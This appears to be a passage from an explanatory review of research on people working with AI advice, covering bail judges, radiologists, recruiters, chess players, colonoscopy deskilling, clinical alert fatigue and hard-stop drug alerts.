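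The person's 90% estimates are correct on average, but badly wrong in the cases where the AI gives 40%. Someone with a record of past disagreements would learn to answer no whenever the two differ, and would get 112 right. Without that record, nobody can tell whether the confident party is usually right. Blackwell's guarantee avoids this problem because it assumes the decision-maker already knows how the truth, their own evidence and the advice vary together.

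Teams can sometimes avoid this problem. A calibrated party who is completely certain, not just 95% sure, is always safe to follow, so one party could make the decisions while the other steps in only for obvious errors. Combining judgments also works when the parties' errors are independent, or when someone has data on how the errors are related. The theorem concerns the worst case, so it proves that a rule must fail in some situation but doesn't show how often that happens in practice.

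### Judges who override risk scores

Court records give some idea of how often people overrule advice at work. Between October 2016 and March 2020, bail judges in a large American city saw a risk score for each defendant and a recommendation to release or detain, which they could overrule. They overruled it for 12% of the defendants recommended for release and 54% of those recommended for detention, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

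Measuring whether the overrides helped requires knowing how detained defendants would have behaved if released, which nobody observes. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, could estimate this because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so defendants whom lenient judges released could stand in for similar defendants whom strict judges detained. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that judges didn't score badly just for being lenient.

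The rate of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or another arrest, was 2.4 percentage points (15%) higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random.

This is a shortfall, and it isn't evidence of harm: the same judges might have done worse still without the scores.

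The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The difference seems to lie in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the stronger judges gave more importance to mental health, drug use and ability to pay, while the weaker ones gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more easily influenced by unrelated cases. After they heard a case in which the defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for other defendants fell by as much as 12 percentage points. Banning overrides would have lowered misconduct on average, but it would also have stopped the few judges whose overrides improved on the algorithm.

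### Can people learn?

All this may describe only beginners. Amin and colleagues' model assumes that misuse is fixed, but people who work with an AI for years might learn when to trust it. The re-analysis of 74 papers by Berger, Burton and colleagues, covered in the previous section, offers some support for this, since teams did somewhat better where people found out which answers had been right.

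About 60% of the radiologists had already used AI tools at work. Before starting, they all saw fifty example X-rays with the AI's output, and the researchers told them that the AI used only the X-ray. They double counted even though they knew about this overlap. Offering some of them a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. Among the judges, the strong and the weak had similar years of experience.

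Judges get little feedback to learn from, since they never find out what a detained defendant would have done. People also need to learn who tends to be right when they and the AI disagree, which is harder than learning how good the AI is. Only 20 of the 120 cases above carry any information about those disagreements.

Agarwal and colleagues cite follow-up analyses in which experience and unaided accuracy did not reliably predict which radiologists gained from the AI, but a realistic view of their own accuracy did. Their experiment didn't test training, so the right kind might still work.

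In an interview for *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025), Alex Moehring, one of the radiology researchers, suggests training people to reason about probabilities and building AI tools that focus on what people miss. Training an AI on what people miss would address the overlap directly, and Amin and colleagues also recommend it. Moehring adds that in a separate experiment with fact-checkers, the main problem was their overconfidence in their own information.

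### Keeping the judgments apart

One answer is to divide the cases between people and the AI, instead of having people combine the AI's advice with their own judgment on every case. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to divide the X-rays, given how their radiologists actually behaved. By their calculation, when a missed diagnosis is serious enough, radiologists should handle about half the cases, in most of them without seeing the AI's output, and the AI should decide the rest. This assumes that radiologists would read a case the same way if they knew it had been sent to them because the AI was unsure.

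Another design keeps a person involved in every case. In the *hybrid confirmation tree*, a person and an AI answer independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, decides between them.

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) compared the tree with ordinary AI advice on ten datasets containing about 41,800 recorded decisions, on subjects from skin cancer and colonoscopy to deepfakes and rearrest. The tree was more accurate on all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled gain of about 4.5 points.

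The tree's gain comes from cases where the person and the AI disagreed. In about 21 of every 100 cases, the AI was right and the person had started out wrong. People who saw the advice switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time in these cases, while the second person in the tree sided with the AI 71% of the time. In about 13 of every 100 cases, the AI was wrong and the person had started out right. Here, people who saw the advice did better, keeping their correct answer 80% of the time, while the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. Compared with showing people the advice, the tree therefore gained about eight correct answers per 100 cases and lost about four.

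That trade is worthwhile only because the AI was right in 77% of cases. It also takes more labour, since 22% to 49% of cases needed a second person. Some of the gain may come from adding that person, and a comparison with two people who both see the AI's advice would help to settle this. The tree did poorly when people were weak at the task. On hotel reviews, where people alone were barely better than chance, it did worse than some versions of AI advice with explanations. Berger and colleagues calculated its accuracy by pairing past decisions, so nobody in these data actually worked as a tiebreaker.

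The tree's answer is always the majority view of two people and an AI, though it consults the second person only when the first disagrees with the AI. Peng and colleagues prove that majority voting can do worse than every individual voter, so the tree's results on ten datasets don't guarantee that it will do well on another. It fails when the first person and the AI make the same mistake, which can happen even if they read the same blurred X-ray separately, because it then accepts their answer without consulting the second person.

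## When people look less carefully and lose skill

The argument that accurate advice cannot hurt also depends on people looking as carefully, and knowing as much, with an AI as without one. A radiologist who only glances at a scan because the AI has already read it does not meet this condition, since people can fall back on their own judgment only if they have formed one.

Suppose a radiologist approves an AI's "no fracture" after five seconds, and there is a fracture. The radiologist may have correctly judged that a longer look at cases like this one isn't worth the time (*rational delegation*). They may have studied the scan properly but given the AI's answer too much weight (*automation bias*). They may have drifted into a quicker look than the case deserved (*reduced effort*). And after a year of quick looks, they might have missed the fracture however long they looked (*skill loss*).

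In all four cases the person clicks "approve", but the remedies differ. A bonus for accuracy may get people to put in effort again, but it won't restore a lost skill. Rational delegation may need no remedy, unless one person saves the time and another suffers from the mistakes.

### Why better advice can mean more mistakes

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper by Dell'Acqua, models a recruiter who must hire or reject each candidate. An AI scores each candidate. The recruiter can follow the score without effort, or make an effort to find out for certain whether the candidate is suitable. A right decision is worth 1, and the effort of checking is valued at C on the same scale. The recruiter therefore checks only when the score puts the chance of suitability between C and 1 − C. Outside that range, the risk of a mistake is too small to justify the effort.

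A more precise AI produces more scores that look decisive, so the recruiter checks fewer candidates. In the model, a number *a* sets the AI's precision. If half the candidates are suitable, the AI alone is wrong (1/2)^a of the time. The recruiter rejects without checking below a score t, and hires without checking above 1 − t, where

**t / (1 − t) = (C / (1 − C))^(1/(a − 1))**

The team's error rate is then t^a. With C at one-tenth of the value of a right decision, the formulas give:

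| AI's accuracy alone | Candidates the recruiter checks | Team's mistakes per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (useless) | All | 0 |
| 75% | 80% | 10 |
| 85% | 49% | 16 |
| 97% | 10% | 7 |

When the AI's accuracy improves from 75% to 85%, the team makes six more mistakes per 1,000 candidates. The recruiter is still better off, because their combined loss from effort and mistakes falls from 90 to 65 per 1,000. The employer, who bears the mistakes but not the effort, is worse off. The recruiter in this model isn't lazy or biased, so training them to reason better would change nothing.

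The model assumes that checking always reveals the truth, so a recruiter with no AI never makes a mistake and every imperfect AI does harm. Dell'Acqua made this assumption to keep the mathematics simple. He notes that if checking were fallible, accuracy would still dip as the AI improved, but it would exceed the unaided person's accuracy once the AI was good enough.

### An experiment with 181 recruiters

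To test the model, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters from a freelance platform and paid them their usual rates, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter judged 44 applications for a software job, based only on the applicants' mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that included a mathematics test, so he knew the right answers.

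He randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with an AI that was correct about 75%, about 85%, or 100% of the time, and he told those with an AI how accurate it was. The recruiters judged 12 practice applications with feedback, then 32 more without feedback, and the results include only those 32. He measured effort by how long recruiters spent on each application and how often they clicked, since they had to click to uncover each part of a CV.

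| Help | Right decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 20.2 |
| AI right 75% of the time | 75.4% | 30.2 |
| AI right 85% of the time | 74.4% | 18.8 |
| AI always right | 84.8% | 18.8 |

(The figures for the three AI groups are the average without AI plus the estimated effect of each AI.)

Recruiters with the weaker AI did one percentage point better than those with the stronger AI, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). Dell'Acqua also scored each decision on a ten-point scale that rewarded confidence in right answers and punished confidence in wrong ones. The weaker-AI group's lead was larger on this scale and close to the usual threshold for significance (p of 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the statistical controls). The evidence that a better AI led to worse decisions therefore comes mostly from how confident the recruiters were in their answers.

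The evidence on effort is stronger, though it doesn't quite match the paper's title. Recruiters with the 85% AI hadn't "fallen asleep" compared with recruiters who had no AI, since they spent about as long on each application. But recruiters with the 75% AI spent ten seconds longer. The number of clicks barely differed between the groups, so the extra time didn't go on uncovering more of the CV. They may have thought harder about what they saw, or a doubtful recommendation may have taken longer to deal with.

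The largest loss in the experiment came from recruiters deferring too little to the AI. The main complaint in Collins (2024), *Human-AI collaboration*, is that the 85%-accurate AI would have done far better alone than the 74% accuracy it achieved with a recruiter in charge. Recruiters followed that AI about 74% of the time. Together, these figures imply that in every 100 applications, recruiters corrected about 8 of the AI's 15 mistakes and rejected about 18 of its 85 right answers.

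By the same arithmetic, recruiters with the weaker AI must have rejected roughly 95% of its mistakes, since they followed it about 53% of the time and were right about 75% of the time. People who are right 72% of the time on their own are unlikely to do that, so either "following" has a narrower meaning in the paper or one of the averages is wrong.

Collins adds that the descriptions of the two AIs differed in wording as well as accuracy, and the recruiters may have reacted to the wording. One AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other had performed "well" and made "some". He doubts that the difference in the recruiters' accuracy would replicate, but is more hopeful about the difference in the time they spent.

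No replication has settled the matter, and the paper has been described as showing more than it did. In a passage Collins quotes from *Co-Intelligence*, Ethan Mollick writes that recruiters with the high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with none. In the paper, they did an estimated two points better, a difference that could be due to chance. In 2026, the HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* still called the results "clear and striking" and cited the 2022 working paper.

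People don't always put in less effort when they get advice, either. The radiologists in the previous section took slightly longer with an AI than without one, and in a separate fact-checking experiment, effort fell only a little.

### Better on average, worse on the severe cases

A small loss of attention can matter a great deal if it affects the wrong cases. Suppose a clinic sees 900 routine and 100 severe cases. A doctor working alone gets 85% of the routine cases and 90% of the severe ones right. An AI gets 95% and 80% right. When the doctor sees the AI's answers, they accept nearly all of them, but still catch a quarter of the severe cases that the AI gets wrong.

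| | Routine cases right | Severe cases right | Overall accuracy | Severe cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 765 of 900 | 90 of 100 | 85.5% | 10 |
| AI alone | 855 of 900 | 80 of 100 | 93.5% | 20 |
| Team | 855 of 900 | 85 of 100 | 94.0% | 15 |

Overall accuracy rises from 85.5% to 94%, and the team beats both the doctor and the AI, which is synergy by that measure. But the team misses 15 severe cases, compared with 10 for the doctor alone, so the advice does harm among severely ill patients. The team makes 90 fewer routine errors and five more severe ones, so the advice does more harm than good if a severe miss is more than 18 times as harmful as a routine error.

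The doctor would have to catch half of the AI's 20 severe misses to get back to 10. That shouldn't be hard for someone who gets 90% of severe cases right alone. If the doctor's errors were independent of the AI's, and the doctor looked as carefully as before, the team would miss only two. But a doctor who checks all 1,000 cases encounters one of these misses every 50 cases on average, and each of the other 49 checks gives the doctor a little more reason to think checking is a waste of time.

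A clinic that recorded only overall accuracy would see only a gain of 8.5 points. To find the harm, it would have to count severe misses separately and compare them with the number from before its doctors used the AI.

### "Look here" or "do this"

Whether advice replaces people's own effort may depend on how much of the problem it solves for them. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues tested this with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, 36 of whom held master titles. In some games, the AI revealed the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it marked such moments as important without suggesting a move. The players also played games with no help. Chess suits this question because computers play far better than people, so bad advice can't explain a bad result.

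Players who saw the best move played better at that moment, but on the moves that followed, without help, they made more mistakes and took longer to decide. Players who got only a "look here" signal improved less at the critical moment, but they also played better afterwards. Among expert players, the signal alone brought over 70% of the benefit of being told the move. Weaker players gained less from it, presumably because knowing that a position is critical doesn't help much if you can't find the move.

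Over the whole game, players did better with either kind of help than with none, so the recommended moves did no harm in the sense used here. They did have a delayed negative effect, which offset part of the gain.

Poulidis and colleagues attribute the later mistakes partly to reduced effort. The slower play suggests another explanation, which fits their name for the effect, "uncharted waters". A strong move often belongs to a plan, and a player who makes the move without having found the plan ends up in an unfamiliar position. That player may be trying as hard as ever but understand the game less well. The same could happen to someone who accepts an AI's treatment recommendation and must then manage the patient alone. The problem may not arise in work made up of separate cases, such as reading a pile of unrelated X-rays, because one decision doesn't affect the next.

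### What deliberately wrong advice can show

Many researchers who study overreliance deliberately give people wrong advice, because anyone who follows it has clearly failed to catch an error. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five such experiments with 3,132 participants. They asked six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and always allowed participants to decline to answer. They chose an AI model that got nearly all of the questions wrong.

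In one of the experiments, people declined to answer 44% of the time without the AI and 3% of the time when they could consult it. In another, access to the AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 30% to 76%. Unrequested advice reduced people's willingness to decline about as much as advice they could choose to consult.

Participants relied on the AI somewhat less when they gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one. They consulted it on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and their share of right answers rose from 10% to 17%. Their deference was therefore partly a choice about how much care to take.

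Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation can't explain these results because the advice was usually wrong, but the participants didn't know that. A right answer won ten cents and a wrong one lost ten cents, so anyone who thought the AI was right more than half the time could expect to make money by answering. Many people have good reason to think AI is that accurate. When the researchers put their questions to three leading models, all three failed on the hardest question but were frequently right on the others. Whether trust is reasonable depends on what a person could have known beforehand, and these participants had little information for judging the advice.

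The fall in accuracy is almost no evidence about accurate systems, since people who follow an AI that is nearly always wrong will nearly always be wrong. When the AI was wrong, about 88% of responses were wrong too, 10% were right and the rest were "I don't know". If people accepted right answers as readily as wrong ones, then by a rough calculation, access to the AI would raise their score above the unaided 28% once the AI was right on about 23% of the questions.

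When a good AI gets a question wrong, people may still give a confident wrong answer where they would otherwise have said "I don't know". Such errors are rare with a good AI, but people may be no better at catching them, and a long run of right answers could make them worse at it.

Doctors show a similar pattern. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians treated 60 fictitious patients for an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. The physicians saw the outcome after each patient, so they could have learned that the labels made no difference.

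They gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Since the drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, the lower treatment rate would mean about five fewer recoveries among the 30 patients with the worse label. In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still gave it to 78% of one group and 37% of the other, and they rated its effectiveness at 68 and 47 on a scale where the correct answer was zero.

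The labels seem to have distorted the evidence that could have shown they were wrong. A physician who rarely treats patients labelled "less sensitive" rarely sees one recover after treatment. Hospitals run the same risk with an accurate AI, because doctors it steers away from a treatment don't learn when that treatment would have worked.

Nobody in these experiments treated patients without labels, so the results can't show how much worse the physicians did than they would have done alone. Even without an AI, people often come to believe in useless treatments when most patients recover anyway. Vinas and colleagues also concede that a doctor who faces an unknown disease may reasonably defer to a classification system if they have no reason to think it is untested.

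An AI that is mostly right but makes the same kind of mistake each time it fails is a better model of an accurate system. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants classified 60 simulated tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells. The AI was right on 50 samples and wrong on the ten with 40% dark cells. People who saw its advice tended to repeat its error on those ten, and they kept making it after the researchers took the AI away, even though anyone could have found the right answer by looking at the cells.

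*Warning people about the risk of AI error* used the same kind of task to compare students told that the AI was 80% correct, that it was 20% wrong, or nothing about its accuracy. The two statements are equivalent, but the warning about error reduced how much of the AI's bias students picked up. This gives some support to Collins's suspicion that wording affected the recruiters.

To measure how often people catch a particular accurate system's errors, an experimenter has to mix a realistic number of wrong answers in with the right ones, as tests with planted errors do.

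### The legal risk of disagreeing

Legal risk can also give doctors a reason to defer to AI, regardless of how likely it is to be right. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes experiments in which Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues presented simulated malpractice cases to mock jurors. When the radiologist had overruled an AI that flagged the problem, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient in a case about a missed brain bleed, and 78.7% did in a case about a missed lung cancer. Fewer sided with the patient when the AI had missed the problem too.

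A radiologist who agrees with the AI can share the blame for a miss, while one who overrules it carries the blame alone for the same miss. Jurors also hear mostly about cases where overruling the AI went wrong, because patients have no reason to sue when a radiologist correctly dismisses a false alarm and spares them a biopsy.

In the recruiter model, this amounts to a penalty for using one's own judgment. A radiologist who is fairly sure that a flag is false may still order another scan, because the patient and the insurer bear most of its cost, while the radiologist would bear the cost of a lawsuit. Deferring to the AI in this way is rational for the doctor but can be bad for the patient. Training radiologists to judge the AI's reliability may therefore change their beliefs without changing their decisions.

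Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they learned how often the AI was wrong, so publishing error rates might weaken the incentive to defer to it. The American Medical Association went further in November 2026 and called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. All of the evidence on jurors comes from invented cases, and there are few real precedents. But doctors' behaviour depends on what they expect a jury to do, so fear of a verdict could encourage them to defer to the AI even before a court rules on such a case.

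### Do doctors lose the skill itself?

Doctors who pay less attention while the AI is on may also perform worse when it is off. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

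In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI that marks suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopies. It turned on or off automatically depending on the date. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without the AI fell from 28.4% (795 examinations) to 22.4% (648 examinations), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

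With the AI on, the same clinics found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations. Whether the AI helped depends on which "person alone" we compare it with. The detection rate was about three percentage points higher than that of doctors working without the AI in the same months, which counts as augmentation. It was also about three points lower than before the AI arrived, which would be harm, although that difference could be chance. A randomised trial that starts after doctors have got used to an AI can make only the first comparison. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that such trials may therefore have overstated the benefit of AI in colonoscopy.

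But this was a before-and-after study, and Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme at almost the same time, on 1 January 2022. The clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 over periods of similar length. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, and the doctors may have been more rushed. The study didn't record how long they spent looking. The drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but that adjustment couldn't account for differences the clinics hadn't recorded.

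Chance may also have exaggerated the fall. The detection rate fell by 12 points at the clinic that started highest, at 39.7%, and by much less at clinics that started near 22%, as would be expected if the top clinic had been partly lucky in the first three months. The number of advanced adenomas (those most likely to become cancer) found per examination hardly changed, from 0.062 to 0.063, so if doctors did miss more growths, the missed ones may have been mostly the less dangerous kind.

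Even if the AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost skill. They had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and it would be odd for that ability to decay in three months. It seems more likely that they got into the habit of waiting for the AI's marker and kept doing so on days when no marker would appear. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused, and cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less over the screen during AI-assisted colonoscopy.

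In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable reading, which they call skill reallocation. Doctors who leave the spotting to an AI may put more care into exposing every fold of the bowel. This does no harm as long as the AI works, and they recommend regular practice with it switched off. In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń and two co-authors describe their study as hypothesis-generating.

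A Norwegian study has since tested the hypothesis with a better design and found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of an AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rates were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjustment for the mix of patients, the less experienced doctors' rate afterwards was no different from their rate before the AI.

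The two studies could both be right. The Polish doctors were alternating between days with AI and days without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. A bad habit that fades once the AI is gone would produce both results. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps under 5 mm, so it could have missed a decline in finding small ones. The study is too small to rule out a loss, since its margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study.

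Pedersen and colleagues also describe a study by Okumura and others in which doctors' detection without AI held steady over three years, though their growing experience could have hidden a decline. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of lost skill among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one. Skill loss is therefore a plausible risk for experienced doctors, but that study's result is uncertain.

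People who are still learning may instead never acquire the skill. The evidence on this is mixed. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared six doctors after their training and found that those who had trained with an AI did better in later independent work. With only six doctors, the difference could easily be due to the individuals rather than how they were trained.

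A much larger trial in a Turkish high school found that the effect depended on what the AI gave the students. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, assigned nearly a thousand students to practise mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, a version that gave hints written with teachers' help, or only their books and notes. Compared with the book group, students scored 48% higher on the practice problems with the ordinary chatbot and 127% higher with the hints. On a later exam without any AI, the ordinary chatbot group scored 17% lower than the book group, while the hint group scored about the same as the book group.

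The exam came soon after the practice, so the trial measured what students had learned that day, not how a skill fades over months. The ordinary chatbot also got many of the problems wrong, which may account for some of the loss in exam scores. But the students with hints had higher practice scores and no loss in the exam, so getting help did not by itself stop the others from learning. The ordinary chatbot gave complete solutions on request, and many students asked for them.

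## When alerts use up attention

A clinician can dismiss an alert only after noticing it, and noticing it takes time and breaks concentration. The argument that accurate advice cannot hurt leaves this cost out. If c is the cost of attending to the advice, in the same units as the loss from bad decisions, then the advice helps only when

**min E[L(Y, d(H, A))] + c < min E[L(Y, d(H))]**

So advice can do harm even when people weigh it perfectly and look as carefully as before. This happens when the advice does less good than the time spent reading it would have done elsewhere. The loss is hard to measure because it often falls on someone else. For example, a doctor who spends ten minutes on one patient's alert has less time for other patients.

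### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose 10 of 1,000 hospital patients have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An alert with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% flags 9 of the 10. It also flags 5% of the other 990, or about 50 patients. The alert's positive predictive value, the share of its alerts that are correct, is therefore 9 out of about 59, or 15%.

If each alert takes ten minutes to check, the staff spend almost ten hours on them. Here is what happens when the developers improve one error rate and leave the other alone:

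| Sensitivity | Specificity | True alerts | False alerts | Positive predictive value | Checking time per true alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 9 | 50 | 15% | 65 minutes |
| 100% | 95% | 10 | 50 | 17% | 60 minutes |
| 90% | 99% | 9 | 10 | 48% | 21 minutes |

Patients without sepsis outnumber those with it by 99 to 1, so cutting false alarms reduces the workload a great deal, while catching every case barely changes it.

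The figure of 65 minutes per patient is too low if the staff would have noticed most of these patients anyway. If they would have spotted seven of the nine, the alert helps them find only two more, at about five hours of staff time each. That is well worth it on a quiet ward, but may not be on a ward where the five hours are taken from sicker patients.

Real alerts also go off repeatedly. At two Duke University hospitals, a warning score for deteriorating patients produced 175,357 alerts, and some patients set off more than 100 in a day. Nurses ignored 86% of the alerts, and the score had no detectable effect on deaths or transfers to intensive care, according to Amusa, Okunola and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*.

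### Fatigue or good sense?

An override rate of 86% could come from nurses who had stopped paying attention or from nurses who reviewed every alert carefully. In the sepsis example, a nurse who investigated every alert and judged each one correctly would still dismiss 85% of them.

*Alert fatigue* means responding less to alerts, including true ones, because there are so many. *Sensible disregard* means dismissing an alert because it is unlikely to matter, which a good clinician would do even if it were the only alert that day. To tell them apart, a researcher has to measure how often people respond to true alerts as the number of alerts rises and their quality stays the same. Nurses are fatigued if, under these conditions, they act on 90% of true alerts when ten alerts arrive each week but on 60% when fifty arrive.

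Most studies record only how often alerts are overridden, and the published rates run from 49% to 96%. But *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two explanations for alert fatigue. It used records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, who typically received more than 4,000 reminders and about 1,000 drug alerts a year. One explanation was overload, in which people have too many alerts to sort the useful from the useless. The other was desensitisation, in which people respond less to an alert the longer they have been receiving it.

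The data fitted the explanation of overload better. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each extra reminder per visit, and they accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats about the same patient. The number of patients they saw made no difference. Their response to six newly introduced reminders did not fade over time. However, a different study that Ancker and colleagues cite found that doctors' response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

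The 30% figure could partly reflect good judgment by clinicians. The study compared clinicians with one another and could not determine which of more than a million reminders deserved a response. A doctor who considered a reminder last month has little reason to respond when it appears again. Unlike this study, an earlier review found no relation between the number of alerts and the share overridden, and even in this study's records, clinicians who got more drug alerts accepted *more* of their reminders.

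Interviews don't settle the question either. One clinician quoted in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* reported no fatigue, because the hospital's alerts were so poor that nobody relied on them. The practical damage is easier to document. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors. Thirty reported mainly negative effects, and in some of those, staff had deliberately switched the alarms off.

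### The kidney-injury trial

An alert with almost no false alarms can still interrupt people constantly. The kidney-injury alert in Connecticut and Rhode Island appeared whenever a clinician who could write orders opened the patient's record. Answering it silenced it for 48 hours, but only for that clinician. The 6,030 patients generated 226,316 alerts, about 38 each, including alerts for the usual-care group that the software logged but didn't display.

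The main result was flat. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients with alerts and 20.9% of those without had died, needed dialysis or developed a more severe kidney injury (relative risk 1.02, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.13). The deaths look different once the hospitals are split by whether they train doctors:

| Hospitals | Deaths with alerts | Deaths without alerts | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
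| Four teaching hospitals | 213 (7.9%) | 232 (9.0%) | 0.89 (0.74 to 1.06) |
| Two non-teaching hospitals | 59 (15.6%) | 33 (8.6%) | 1.82 (1.22 to 2.72) |

There is reason to take the second row seriously. Wilson and colleagues decided to compare hospitals before the alert had gone live at either of the two. Adjusting for how ill the patients were lowers the relative risk to 1.58, which is still an increase. The death rate under usual care wasn't unusually low either, since it had also been 8.6% at those hospitals two years earlier.

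However, the researchers chose the split into teaching and non-teaching hospitals after seeing the results. A test for differences among all six hospitals, without that grouping, is borderline (P = 0.05). The researchers also looked for a mechanism, but intravenous fluids, drugs, kidney consultations, the type of clinician who saw the alert and the number of other alerts did not explain the deaths. Across the six hospitals, the alert changed care only slightly. Within a day, 38.4% of patients with alerts got an order for a fluid drip, against 34.8% of those without. It is hard to see how changes that small could nearly double the death rate at any hospital.

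Wilson and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that alerts distracted clinicians from more important care. Their trial could have detected only part of this effect, because it randomised individual patients and the same clinicians looked after both groups. If an alert about one patient delayed care for another, the second patient was equally likely to be in either group, so the harm would not have shown up as a difference between the groups.

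Other studies make it unlikely that kidney alerts cause large harm on average. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found no clear effect on deaths (relative risk 0.96, 0.89 to 1.03). With alerts, kidney injuries worsened slightly less often and more patients had dialysis, though the evidence on dialysis was very weak. Only six of the 13 studies were randomised.

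Three of those six came after the six-hospital trial, and all three gave clinicians something to do. The smallest, in Germany, had 200 patients, and the other two were much larger. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023) tested warnings about specific drugs that might be injuring the kidneys. Clinicians stopped at least one such drug within a day for 61.1% of patients with alerts, compared with 55.9% of those without. A smaller share of patients with alerts died, needed dialysis or got worse (23.1% against 25.3%), but that difference could be due to chance.

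In *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) sent kidney injury alerts with general treatment advice to doctors' phones in Nanjing, with a limit of three messages per patient to prevent fatigue. Doctors gave new intravenous fluids to 82.6% of patients with alerts, compared with 61.8% without, and ordered urine tests for 36.2%, compared with 13.0%. Kidney function and survival were no better. Inattention can't explain that result, because the doctors acted on the alerts. Kidney injury lacks a proven treatment, so earlier alerts may not help much.

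### An alert that was hard to override

If clinicians dismiss too many alerts, a hospital can make dismissal harder. Two hospitals in Philadelphia tried this in 2006 and 2007 for alerts about a drug combination known to be dangerous. Patients who take warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. Brian Strom, who led the trial, called this one of the very few drug interactions "that have been shown to matter", according to Penn Medicine's account.

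The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians either to the usual system, in which a pharmacist intervened, or to a "nearly hard stop", which blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. As intended, clinicians gave up the order more often with the hard stop, after 57.2% of hard stops compared with 13.5% of alerts in the usual system.

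After six months the university's review board halted the trial. Four patients in the hard-stop group had needed one of the drugs immediately but got it late, though none came to harm. The delays affected about 2% of the 194 hard stops. Based on the control group's rate, the hard stops prevented roughly 85 orders. Whether that was worth the delays depends on how many of those 85 patients would have bled, which the trial didn't measure.

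The same board had at first refused to approve the trial because it thought the benefit was too obvious to justify a control group.

The kidney-injury and drug-interaction trials show opposite problems. The argument that advice cannot hurt assumes that people are free to ignore it. Clinicians can ignore an ordinary pop-up, but they ignore true alerts as well as false ones. A hard stop takes away most of that freedom, so the alert's mistakes reach the patient. In Philadelphia the alert was right about the drugs every time, but it did not account for whether the patient needed both anyway, as some do (Strom's example was people with HIV).

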